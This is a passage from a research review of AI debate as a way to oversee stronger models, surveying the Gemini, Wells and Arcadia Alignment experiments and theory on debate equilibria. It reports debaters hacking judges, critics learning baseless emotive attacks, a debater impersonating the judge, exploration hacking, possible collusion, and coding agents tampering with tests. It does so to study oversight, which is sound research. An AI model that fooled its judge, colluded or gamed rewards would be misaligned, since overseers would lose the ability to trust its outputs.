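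They also assume that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If that is true, developers can test a method on each new generation of AI and notice when its assumptions fail. The method then only has to work for the next few steps in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Gemini study, told 80,000 Hours that the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem that superintelligence might bring.

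In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team used to avoid work on current Gemini models, partly because those models seemed poor analogies for future risks. They now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for much of the progress to carry over. This view conflicts directly with UK AISI's premise that evidence from current models may be too weak. Shah and Farquhar are discussing a different part of the team's work, but the same reasoning supports training today's models to debate.

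The assumption of gradual progress works well for a problem like the long critiques, which appeared as soon as someone ran the game and could reappear in a milder form with each new judge. It is less suited to failures that may not show up in the measurements, such as exploration hacking or obfuscated arguments.

Kenton and colleagues also change the role people had in the original proposal. An AI model judges the debates, while people write the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol. They think the main benefit of debate is that it prevents bad habits from forming during ordinary training. For example, a coding agent that gets rewarded for tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that reports the tampering could prevent that reward. Catching more of the bad behaviour is useful for this purpose, even without a guarantee that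 debate works against every possible strategy.

They do accept one important condition from the theory, that both debaters must try as hard as they can to win. Two already misaligned models could instead collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and to use training to keep them that way.

Google DeepMind still supports theoretical work. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the team's effort on overseeing stronger AI goes into experiments with debate, but they also list prover-estimator debate among its achievements. Shah, Irpan and colleagues think longer-term research is worth funding, including the application of formal methods to AI, but that a company's main safety plan should rely on methods it could use soon.

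### Limits of the Gemini study

Mathematics is probably an easy case for an AI judge. On questions of value or taste, flattery and plausible arguments may be much harder to tell apart from good reasoning. Kenton and colleagues consider the move to tasks without a checkable answer the most important open question. They suggest training smaller debaters with a smaller judge, and treating the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, as correct. This would show whether debate brings the smaller judge's verdicts closer to the stronger model's, but it would miss any errors the two share.

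The judge and the debater also come from the same model family, with similar designs and training data. A person supervising a superhuman AI may fail in quite different ways from a model judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that the comparison could be apt if each generation of models actually judges the next.

The researchers don't fully understand why debate worked. They can't explain when reward hacking begins to overtake mathematical learning, why Bob keeps the judge reliable, or why Alice's accuracy levels off below what verified rewards achieve. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so slower training could have delayed hacking. Alice stopped improving well before the end, which suggests that she had converged and wasn't merely learning slowly, but a judge-only run at the same slower pace would be a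 better test.

Debate also takes more training steps to reach its peak. Alice and Bob share one network, so each may interfere with what the other learns. Separate networks would double the memory needed. The dataset and the training algorithm are proprietary, so outside groups can test the main findings only with their own models and methods.

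## Open training experiments: reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection

Two smaller projects from 2026 studied debate training with methods that other researchers can copy. Wells and colleagues trained open-weight debaters by reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment did no training and instead had models write many arguments, then kept the ones that did best with the judge. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch with Buhl and colleagues, mentored both projects, so neither comes from people who distrust theory.

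### Better answers from a worsening judge

In the experiments by Wells and colleagues, one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both debaters. The judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and each turn could run to 768 tokens. They compared four ways of training:

- **Consultancy.** The judge reads the proposer's solution and nothing else.
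- **Two-turn debate.** The judge also reads a critique.
- **Four-turn debate.** The proposer replies to the critique, and the critic makes a closing statement.
- **Verified rewards.** The answer key sets the reward.

They expected consultancy to do worst and verified rewards to do best. With the Llama judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, and both kinds of debate finished between consultancy and verified rewards. When they repeated the experiment with the Qwen model as its own judge, the four runs finished with about the same accuracy. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, so a critic had little to add.

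Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts in the four-turn debates became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In four-turn debates, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

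The answers kept improving because training compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that get a higher reward than the average. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer loses most debates, but right solutions still get a higher reward on average, so training favours them. Arcadia Alignment notes that a judge only has to be informative on average, as with any imperfect reward. The improvement stops if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, which is roughly what happened to Gemini debaters without a word limit.

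Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life. Each curve comes from a single run, and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also hadn't tested which parts of the debate caused the gain.

### Back to the rules of the game

Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's baseless criticism to the rules of the debate. The critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution, so it gains nothing by honestly agreeing. It also speaks last in both versions of debate. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour with both judges and expect it with other models and tasks.

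They distinguish the prompts and initial weights, which determine how the debaters behave at first, from the order of turns and the judge's criteria, which determine what behaviour training rewards. With enough training, the effect of a prompt may fade, as Kenton and colleagues saw with the Gemini critic they had prompted to be honest. Making a critic honest therefore probably requires changing what it is rewarded for.

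Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. The penalty requires somebody to decide whether a criticism is baseless, and the judge has just shown that it can't. Simultaneous statements would take away the last word, but the critic could still save a false accusation for its closing statement, which nobody answers. Wells and colleagues don't know whether patches like these can produce a robust protocol or whether each will uncover a subtler failure.

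In another design, each debater proposed a solution, but the two solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then either agreed or argued about trivial details.

A theorist could fairly say that this is the guesswork a proof is supposed to reduce. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues leave the critic no room for rhetoric. Wells and colleagues chose a proposer and a critic partly because prover-estimator debate has a similar structure, but they let the critic write freely, and the trouble arose in that free text. On the other hand, they wouldn't have learned from the theorems how soon strong language sways a small judge, or that the proposer would keep improving anyway.

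### Why the Gemini judge held up better

The Gemini critic wasn't rewarded for honesty either, and it also had the last word in two-turn debates, but its judge stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues point to several differences. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which were easier, and was close to its limit as a judge and critic. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. The Gemini debaters were more capable and had harder problems and more to learn, and training updated all their weights.

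Easy problems could well encourage baseless criticism. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only the wrong ones can win at most one debate in ten against an accurate judge. Nearly all the remaining reward comes from getting correct solutions rejected. On harder problems, real mistakes are more common, so a critic can win more debates by finding them. A tight cap on reasoning makes those mistakes harder to find, which again favours baseless criticism.

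I suspect the word limit on critiques matters at least as much. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words per turn, and the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge when it had no word limit. The judge's ability probably matters too. The weakened Gemini judge did better when Alice spoke last, as Wells and colleagues would have predicted. But nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

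Gemini's judge accepted wrong answers when it had no critic, whereas the Qwen and Llama judges rejected right ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong answers the worse error in a reward, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. This may partly explain why the Qwen proposer kept improving while the Gemini model trained without a critic eventually got worse.

### Selection in place of training

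Wells and colleagues put the cost of a run at about $250 for 100 steps. Four set-ups with three repeats each would cost $3,000, and a larger model could easily cost ten times as much. Outsiders also can't put a company's best models through a training run of their own design. Arcadia Alignment therefore imitated training by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N outputs and the highest-scoring one survives. Its version is nested, meaning that both debaters select:

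1. A model writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. A weaker judge reads each resulting debate and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
4. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that bring the score down furthest. If there are rebuttals, the proposer first favours those that bring it back up.
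5. The proposer favours the solutions that score best against this critic.
6. The researchers check how often the favoured solutions are actually right.

Best-of-n selection draws n items from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, so a larger n means stronger selection. In a pool of N items, the one ranked r-th from the bottom is kept with probability (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n. The researchers can therefore calculate the effect of more or less selection on either player from the same samples, without running the models again.

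A made-up example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows how it works. The numbers are the judge's scores:

| Solution | No critic | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average critique | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

A best-of-2 proposer picks the higher-scoring solution three times in four. Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher, so accuracy falls from 50% to 25%. With an average critique, the right solution scores higher, and accuracy rises to 75%. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times in four. This lowers both solutions' scores but doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

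A stronger critic therefore matters only if it changes the ranking, and the change can be for the worse. Suppose the judge believes a false critique of the right solution, whose two scores become 0.80 and 0. The right solution still has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.35 for the wrong one, but with the best-of-2 critic it scores 0.20 and the wrong one scores 0.225.

### A critic helped, but a stronger critic didn't

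For its main results, Arcadia Alignment used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a much smaller Qwen model as the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC visual puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean. Sonnet could solve each of them sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time, so there was room to improve.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and on programming and Lean it reduced judge hacking. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often.

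Debate also gives the judge more text to read, and generating that text takes compute. The researchers therefore tried spending the same number of tokens on extra thinking for the proposer. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. A critic that picked the most damaging of ten critiques did about as well as one that didn't pick, and the same was true of rebuttals. The pattern was the same with other debaters and judges, on 30 questions chosen more randomly, and when the judge could reason before its verdict on the programming problems.

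Although the averages don't show it, a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems because it was better at finding an input on which the program fails. One program was meant to calculate how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and it used a formula that had been checked against a single example. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two leaves, calculated the true answer as 6, and concluded that the formula was right for that tree. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated the true answer for the same tree as 4, and the judge's score fell to zero.

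The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach a leaf, one to come back, and three more on average to reach the other leaf. The formula gives 6, so the judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on a counterexample that contained a mistake. Arcadia Alignment lists this critique as a success. It was more persuasive than the weak one and led to the right verdict, but its error shows that selecting critiques by the judge's score doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic.

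On another problem, even the best-of-10 critic couldn't find a failing input. It identified a search method that looked unsafe, but the program gave the right answer on every input the critic worked through. Optimising the critic lowered the proposer's accuracy on this problem.

### Does the critic need training?

Debate theory relies on a strong opponent, and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes that training has produced one. If a fixed critic works just as well, there is much less reason to use self-play. Wells and colleagues, who had seen an early draft, thought the finding weakened one of the main reasons for using debate, which is that each debater trains against an adversary.

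I don't think the results go that far. The theorems are about a proposer that will use any argument the critic can't answer. A best-of-20 proposer only chooses among solutions that Sonnet would already write, so it would rarely find a trick like impersonating the judge, which the Gemini proposer learned over many training steps. A fixed critic may catch a model's ordinary mistakes and still miss the ones the model learns to make because that critic overlooks them. This would also explain why Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a frozen critic in their preliminary training runs. Arcadia Alignment offers a similar explanation, that optimising the critic might help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the unoptimised debate.

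The fixed critic was also a hard baseline to beat. Its prompt forbade it to concede, so it was adversarial from the start. Its score for each solution was an average over many critiques, whereas in training a solution would typically get one or a few. A commenter who followed this up found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, but that selecting the most damaging ones added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

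A greater concern for theorists is that critics could win without being right. In the theorems, the judge is reliable about the final claim, so a critic that plays better is also more useful. In both projects, a critic could play better by being more intimidating. Losses from false counterexamples could then cancel out gains from real ones, leaving the average unchanged.

A judge like this would also undermine the safety case sketch's test, which freezes Alice and trains Bob further to see whether her reward falls. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, Bob's training did reduce the proposer's reward, but largely because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. A developer who relied on the test could wrongly conclude that Alice had been holding back.

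Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have settled whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The sample is small, and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger because they depend on fewer solutions and critiques, eventually only a handful. A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. As a result, a critic would often announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and then find a real one after the judge already had reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might gain more from selection.

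Best-of-N also selects separately for each question, so it can't detect a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on the rest. This is a serious gap because Kenton and colleagues found that tricks against a judge carry over to new questions quite easily. The method is cheap only compared with training a frontier model. A full tree needs about 52,500 debater calls and costs roughly $500 per question, or about $14,000 for 28 questions.

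Arcadia Alignment argues that success under best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to succeed in reinforcement learning. I doubt that it's necessary, because training, unlike selection, can give a critic abilities that the model doesn't already show, and in the Gemini study the benefit of debate emerged during training. Best-of-N is still worth using as a filter, because a protocol that fails under it is a poor candidate for an expensive training run.

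### From checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

Every task in these two projects has answers that a program or an answer key can check. People want to use debate for fuzzier work, such as interpreting an experiment or choosing a research direction. Arcadia Alignment's reason for starting with checkable tasks is that if debate training can't help there, "it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones." UK AISI warns that methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, which would hide the methods' failures.

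Arcadia Alignment's claim and UK AISI's warning are compatible because the first is about debate failing on checkable tasks and the second is about it succeeding on them. Both are true if checkable tasks are generally easier than the rest. In that case, a method that fails on checkable tasks will probably fail on harder ones too, but success on checkable tasks is only weak evidence that it will work on harder ones. UK AISI's warning also makes Arcadia Alignment's claim more plausible, since a method that fails under unusually favourable conditions is unlikely to work under worse ones.

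I would still drop the "almost certainly", because checkable tasks aren't easier in every respect. Debate showed no clear advantage when the Qwen model judged its own debates, but only because the judge barely needed help, so the result is little evidence about tasks where judges do need it. The theory provides a better counterexample. Prover-estimator debate and its successor need stable arguments, and mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, so those protocols could do badly on competition mathematics and well on a question that rests on many independent studies. Likewise, rebuttals did harm on Lean, but that is a weak reason to leave them out of a debate about a research paper.

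Whether these results carry over to fuzzy tasks depends on why debate failed. A judge that is swayed by capital letters and accusations in algebra will probably be swayed more easily on questions of research taste, where the honest side can't use a counterexample to prove its point. I therefore expect the baseless criticism that Wells and colleagues found to appear on fuzzy tasks too. I am much less confident that the gain in accuracy will carry over, because much of the critic's value on the programming problems came from finding an input that broke the program, and a research plan has no such input.

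The next experiments need tasks in between. Wells and colleagues are looking for datasets with a credible, easily scored measure of quality on which large open models can still improve. They have had trouble finding them because developers have already trained their models to do well on many of the obvious candidates. Arcadia Alignment also plans to move to tasks that are harder to verify. It is particularly interested in protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler sub-claims, the kind of debate most of the theorems describe.

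## Whether debaters can learn the equilibrium that the theorems describe

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the kind of debate that most of the theorems describe, but neither player learned much. They used prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims and Alice gains when he is wrong.

The theorems describe best play, so they apply to trained debaters only if training gets close to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can train debaters by "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria", but nobody has proved that any method does this for neural networks. Irving told 80,000 Hours about two dangers. Training may start too far from a good equilibrium and drift away, or the algorithm may have no good equilibrium, in which case training harder only makes things worse. A theorem about equilibria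 can rule out the second danger but not the first. Resolution calls debate "useless" if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories used in several earlier debate experiments. Each debate began with the claim that one of the answer options was right. Once Alice had narrowed the claim to a simple enough sub-claim, stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) acted as an oracle and settled it by a majority vote over several checks.

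Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated Bob's weights in every iteration and Alice's in every fifth, so Alice had at most 20 updates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had recommended this kind of schedule.

Bob trained on the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between his probability and the truth. If he gives a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the sub-claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. If he always says 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whatever the truth is. Alice trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding sub-claims that Bob got wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

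Bob's score fluctuated between iterations. It didn't reach some of the worst values that Guan and Hou saw in debates without training, but it didn't steadily improve either, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and Guan and Hou think a frozen Alice would have done about as well. The pattern was the same for Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations.

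A published debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows how poorly the debaters played. Alice's first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and her next one had little to do with the first. Bob could read the whole story, yet his probabilities were all near 0.5.

### How much this counts against the theorem

Guan and Hou don't regard their result as a refutation of the protocol. They do call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", and they argue that the theorem's incentives don't turn into something that gradient-based training can learn. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it departs from the theorem in too many ways:

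| The theorem | The experiment |
|---|---|
| Bob may need far more computing power than Alice | Both were models of the same size |
| Alice can answer every sub-claim in her honest argument | Alice struggled to write relevant sub-claims |
| A fixed rule decides whether a claim holds, given its sub-claims | Guan and Hou describe no such rule |
| Honest arguments are stable | Guan and Hou didn't measure stability |
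| Bob loses whatever Alice gains | Bob learned from the oracle's labels |
| Both players are close to equilibrium | Alice had at most 20 updates in the main run |

The theorem gives a formula for a size of Bob that is guaranteed to be sufficient. With three sub-claims per level, two levels and a tolerance of 0.1, that size is roughly 600,000 calls to Alice for each bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. A much smaller Bob might be enough in practice, but no theorem guarantees that a Bob the same size as Alice is.

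Guan and Hou treated a majority vote of the oracle's checks as reflecting the stability requirement. Repeated checks make the verdict on a single claim more reliable, but stability concerns whether the main claim survives errors in its sub-claims.

Alice's ignorance about her own sub-claims was probably the biggest problem. Under the theorem's payoffs, she can easily beat a Bob who always says 0.5, because whenever she knows whether a sub-claim is true, she can name the direction of his error and gain half the stake. Even if she were right only 60% of the time, she would gain a tenth of the stake on average. The experiment's rewards were somewhat different, but a prover who earns nothing against such an opponent evidently knows little about her own sub-claims.

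The results don't closely match either outcome described in the abstract, which says that agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria. Alice hardly changed and still had easy gains available, so the players weren't at any equilibrium.

Alice's low reward was at least the warning sign that Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell developers to look for, although Bob's skill did little to cause it.

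Bob's failure is more troubling for the theory, because he learned from labeled sub-claims, and in real use nobody could label the sub-claims of an obfuscated argument. If a model can't learn sensible probabilities even with labels, it may have great difficulty learning them from wins and losses. But the models were small, the stories were thousands of words long, and the sub-claims were often incoherent, so any of these could explain the result.

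Training Bob on labels also removed his reason to lie, so this experiment couldn't test the half of the theorem in which an honest Alice can beat any Bob, however dishonest.

Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate with a critic, but report no results for either. A simple control would have helped, because if models of this size couldn't learn the task from plain rewards for right answers, their failure at a harder game would be unsurprising. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they had no questions with deliberately hidden flaws, so we can't draw conclusions about obfuscated arguments from the experiment.

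The failure is therefore mostly evidence against this implementation. Guan and Hou propose next making the oracle reliable, then training Bob alone until his probabilities are good, and then training Alice and Bob together. Li and colleagues' protocol would avoid Bob's difficulty, since he only has to work out how fragile an argument is, but Alice would still have to learn to build arguments from sub-claims she can answer.

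### Finding an equilibrium among too many moves

Game theory has a standard account of how players can learn to reach an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over many rounds by playing the best single move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Classical methods for learning an equilibrium keep a record for every possible move. This is infeasible in debate, where a move is a piece of text and a 1,000-bit message can take about 10^301 forms. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by assuming a different kind of oracle, a black box that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

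Exact best replies aren't enough to guarantee low regret. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable and can lose every round. An earlier proof shows that if an algorithm has only an oracle for exact best replies, it can't be fast and also avoid regret on the order of √N, where N is the number of possible moves. With 1,000-bit messages, N is about 10^301, which makes this approach hopeless. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret after T rounds falls to the order of √(T ln N). Since ln N is about 693 for these messages, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants and with payoffs between 0 and 1.

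That is a feasible number of debates, but it assumes an oracle that finds the best of 10^301 replies. Finding that reply is the hardest part of the problem, and training is supposed to achieve it. A model engaged in exploration hacking could not serve as the oracle, because it would not reliably give the best reply.

The theorem also applies to the average over all rounds, but a developer normally uses the last version of the model. Two rock-paper-scissors players can cycle through the moves so that each player uses each move a third of the time overall, as in equilibrium, even though both are easy to beat at any given moment.

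Chen and colleagues tested the idea of noise in a small experiment on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with GPT-3.5 as both the debaters and the judge. They added noise to the scores that the debaters saw and made the debaters' replies more random, but didn't train the models. The judge then chose the right answer more often (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence because it was the best result from three variants.

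Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, look for a method that benefits when only a few moves are good. They assume an unknown set of r good moves, each better than every move outside the set whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm builds a list of moves, starting with an arbitrary one and repeatedly adding best replies. Every best reply is a good move, so the list stays short enough for a classical method to handle.

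They bound a stricter quantity called swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing one move with another wherever it occurred, such as citing a new study every time they had cited an old one. The bound is on the order of √(T r³ ln r) and doesn't depend on N. With ten good moves, average swap regret reaches 0.1 after about 230,000 rounds, again leaving out constants. With a thousand, it takes around 700 billion. The bound is therefore useful only if very few arguments are worth making. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the good moves as all grammatically correct sentences, and there are far too many of those for the bound to help.

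In a zero-sum debate, minimizing ordinary regret is enough to reach an equilibrium. The stricter guarantee matters more for games that aren't quite zero-sum, such as Google DeepMind's, where Bob lost reward for going over the word limit.

The larger problem for debate is that a good move means one that the judge rewards. If impersonating the judge works, as it did for the Gemini debater trained without a critic, a faster learner will find that move sooner. Both results are about reaching an equilibrium, and neither establishes that the winning answer at the equilibrium is true. Buzaglo and colleagues haven't yet tried their method on language models.

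### Debaters who don't know the judge

Lechner and colleagues object that in these models, as in earlier theory, the debaters never have to learn how the judge behaves. They think this leaves out the most important part, because an AI's advantage over people probably comes from what it has learned rather than from raw computing power. Even a superhuman AI would be unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can seem to solve an intractable problem because it has learned about the proteins found in nature.

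They model debate as online learning, in which a learner answers one question after another and improves as it goes. Each round has four steps:

1. A question arrives.
2. Alice answers yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge gives a verdict, which both debaters see.

The debaters start with a list of possible judges and don't know which one they face. If they knew the judge, they could work out the right answer to every question, because the right answer is the one an honest Alice can always defend. They see only verdicts on the arguments they used, not the right answers. Lechner and colleagues count how many of Alice's answers are wrong.

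In a small example of how learning can go wrong, there is one question and Alice has two arguments, one of them decisive. If she uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the right answer regardless of Bob's reply, but otherwise the judge repeats whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know the answer or which argument is decisive, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She keeps using one until she loses.

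If Bob always contradicts her, each wrong combination loses the first time she tries it, and she loses 1.5 rounds on average before finding the right one. If Bob always agrees with her, she has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. In that case she wins every round with a wrong answer, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250.

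Both versions of Bob are optimal if measured by their worst-case losses, because Alice might use the decisive argument every time, and then no Bob could win. Lechner and colleagues therefore define Bob's regret as the number of rounds he loses but could have won. Alice's regret is the number of rounds she loses, because a player who knew the judge would never lose as Alice. The sum of the two regrets is always at least the number of wrong answers, so if both are small, Alice is nearly always right.

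Ordinary training would probably teach Bob to contradict Alice, since it rewards him for winning debates, but he has to try contradicting her before training can reward it. If he keeps agreeing with her instead, Alice's reward is perfect and stable even though her answer is wrong, which makes this a good example of exploration hacking.

### When cooperation beats opposition

Lechner and colleagues also describe a case in which, they say, opposed debaters can't learn but cooperating ones can. It has one special question and an endless supply of routine ones. On the special question, the judge gives the right answer whatever the debaters argue. The debaters know that the right answer to every routine question is no, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will hold up, and Bob can win if she guesses wrong. Each routine question is new, so she can't learn from earlier ones.

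Against the best Bob, Alice loses at least half of the routine rounds on average however she plays, so her worst-case regret is at least half the number of rounds. An Alice who answers the special question by tossing a coin, and never learns from the verdicts, does no worse by that measure. But if the special question comes up 1,000 times in a row, she is wrong about 500 times. Debaters who cooperate to answer correctly need only one verdict on the special question, so they make at most one mistake.

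The theorem is weaker than that description suggests. An opposed Alice sees the same verdicts and could remember the answer to the special question without increasing her worst-case regret. Training would push her to remember it, because the right answer always wins on that question. The example shows that minimising worst-case regret is too loose a goal, since it permits an Alice who ignores useful evidence, but it doesn't show that opposition prevents learning.

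Training debaters to cooperate is still a sensible idea, because they can then choose arguments to test how the judge thinks rather than to win. Lechner and colleagues conclude that this is a promising and neglected option.

For AI safety, though, assuming cooperation means assuming much of what debate is meant to produce. The cooperating debaters in the model try to minimise wrong answers, but a developer couldn't reward them for this because nobody observes which answers are wrong. Rewarding both debaters for a favourable verdict would give them an incentive to fool the judge together. Irving and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2018 for making the game zero-sum.

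### The cost of a few wrong verdicts

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues measure exactly how hard a set of possible judges is to learn. They imagine an opponent who picks the questions and verdicts during the debate, as long as the verdicts always fit at least one judge in the set. At the end, the opponent chooses whichever remaining judge makes the largest number of the debaters' past answers wrong. The debate learning dimension, d, is the largest number of mistakes this opponent can force. The best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

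Suppose there is one question and eight possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and one secret argument makes the judge say yes, whichever debater uses it. The two debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need four rounds to test all eight. If Alice alternates between answering yes and no during those four rounds, she is wrong twice. The opponent can always force two mistakes, so the dimension d is 2. In general, 4d arguments give a dimension of d.

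Now suppose the judge can wrongly say no up to three times. The debaters have to test each argument four times before ruling it out, which takes 16 rounds. If Alice alternates, she is wrong eight times.

If d is 10 and the judge can give k = 20 wrong verdicts, there are 40 arguments to test 21 times each. That takes 420 rounds, and Alice is wrong in 210 of them, although fewer than 5% of the verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy does much better in this example, because the opponent can force about kd mistakes on average, or 200 here.

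In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown the right answer after each guess, except for k times when the answer shown is false. The number of mistakes is at most about k plus terms on the order of √(kd) and d, where d is the corresponding dimension for that setting. For the same numbers, this comes to about 44, ignoring constants. The results differ because most verdicts in the debate example reveal very little. Only the secret argument can settle the question, and if the verdict on it is wrong, the debaters have to search all the others again.

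Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any list of judges with dimension d. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and answers by majority vote. In each round, one randomly chosen copy picks the arguments and receives the verdict. If at most k verdicts are wrong, at least three quarters of the copies remain uncorrupted, meaning they never receive a wrong verdict. Whenever the majority is wrong, the chosen copy has at least a one in four chance of being both uncorrupted and wrong, and each uncorrupted copy can be wrong only d times when it is chosen. For d = 10 and k = 20, the limit is 3,200 mistakes, still far more than the 200 that the opponent can force.

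If wrong verdicts keep coming, the debaters may never recover. In another of the paper's examples, three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead to the right verdict. If the fourth pair is the only source of wrong verdicts, debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if the verdict is also wrong in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, it is right in only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of all rounds. The verdicts then contain no information, and Alice will keep getting half of her answers wrong.

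These are worst cases, and the training experiments went much better. The proposer that Wells and colleagues trained kept improving even as its judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Real debaters also start out knowing a good deal about mathematics and how judges behave, whereas the debaters in the model know only the list of possible judges. The result of 200 mistakes also assumes that the judge's errors hide exactly the verdicts that matter. If the judge missed the secret argument at random 5% of the time, testing every argument two or three times would nearly always find it.

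The lower bound is more relevant to judges with systematic blind spots. If a judge always fails to understand one kind of argument, asking again doesn't help, and the debaters may never discover that an argument of that kind was right. Nobody knows how large d is for human judges, or how to measure it, so researchers can't yet use the theorem to predict how many mistakes a real training run would make.

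### What singular learning theory might add

None of these results describes how a neural network learns. Resolution hopes that singular learning theory, the speciality of its co-founders from Timaeus, will help. The theory applies to models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the region of good parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. For example, a toy model might have two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below some small ε form a disc. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, and λ is 1. If the error is just a², so that b makes no difference, the good settings form a strip. The same change in ε makes the strip's area only ten times smaller, and λ is 1/2. A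 low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is in effect simpler.

For Bayesian learning, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains n examples, the theory predicts that the model will favour the solution with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the error per example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest way of debating has an L of 0.01 and a λ of 50, while a cruder trick has an L of 0.02 and a λ of 20. After 10,000 examples, honesty scores about 561 and the trick about 384, so the model favours the trick. After 100,000, honesty scores about 1,576 and the trick about 2,230, and the model switches to honesty.

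The switch could also go the other way. Debate training reduces error measured as reward lost with a particular judge. If a complicated trick earns more reward from that judge than honesty, longer training will favour the trick. This would fit the Gemini runs without a critic, in which accuracy rose before reward hacking became dominant, but nobody has measured λ in such a run.

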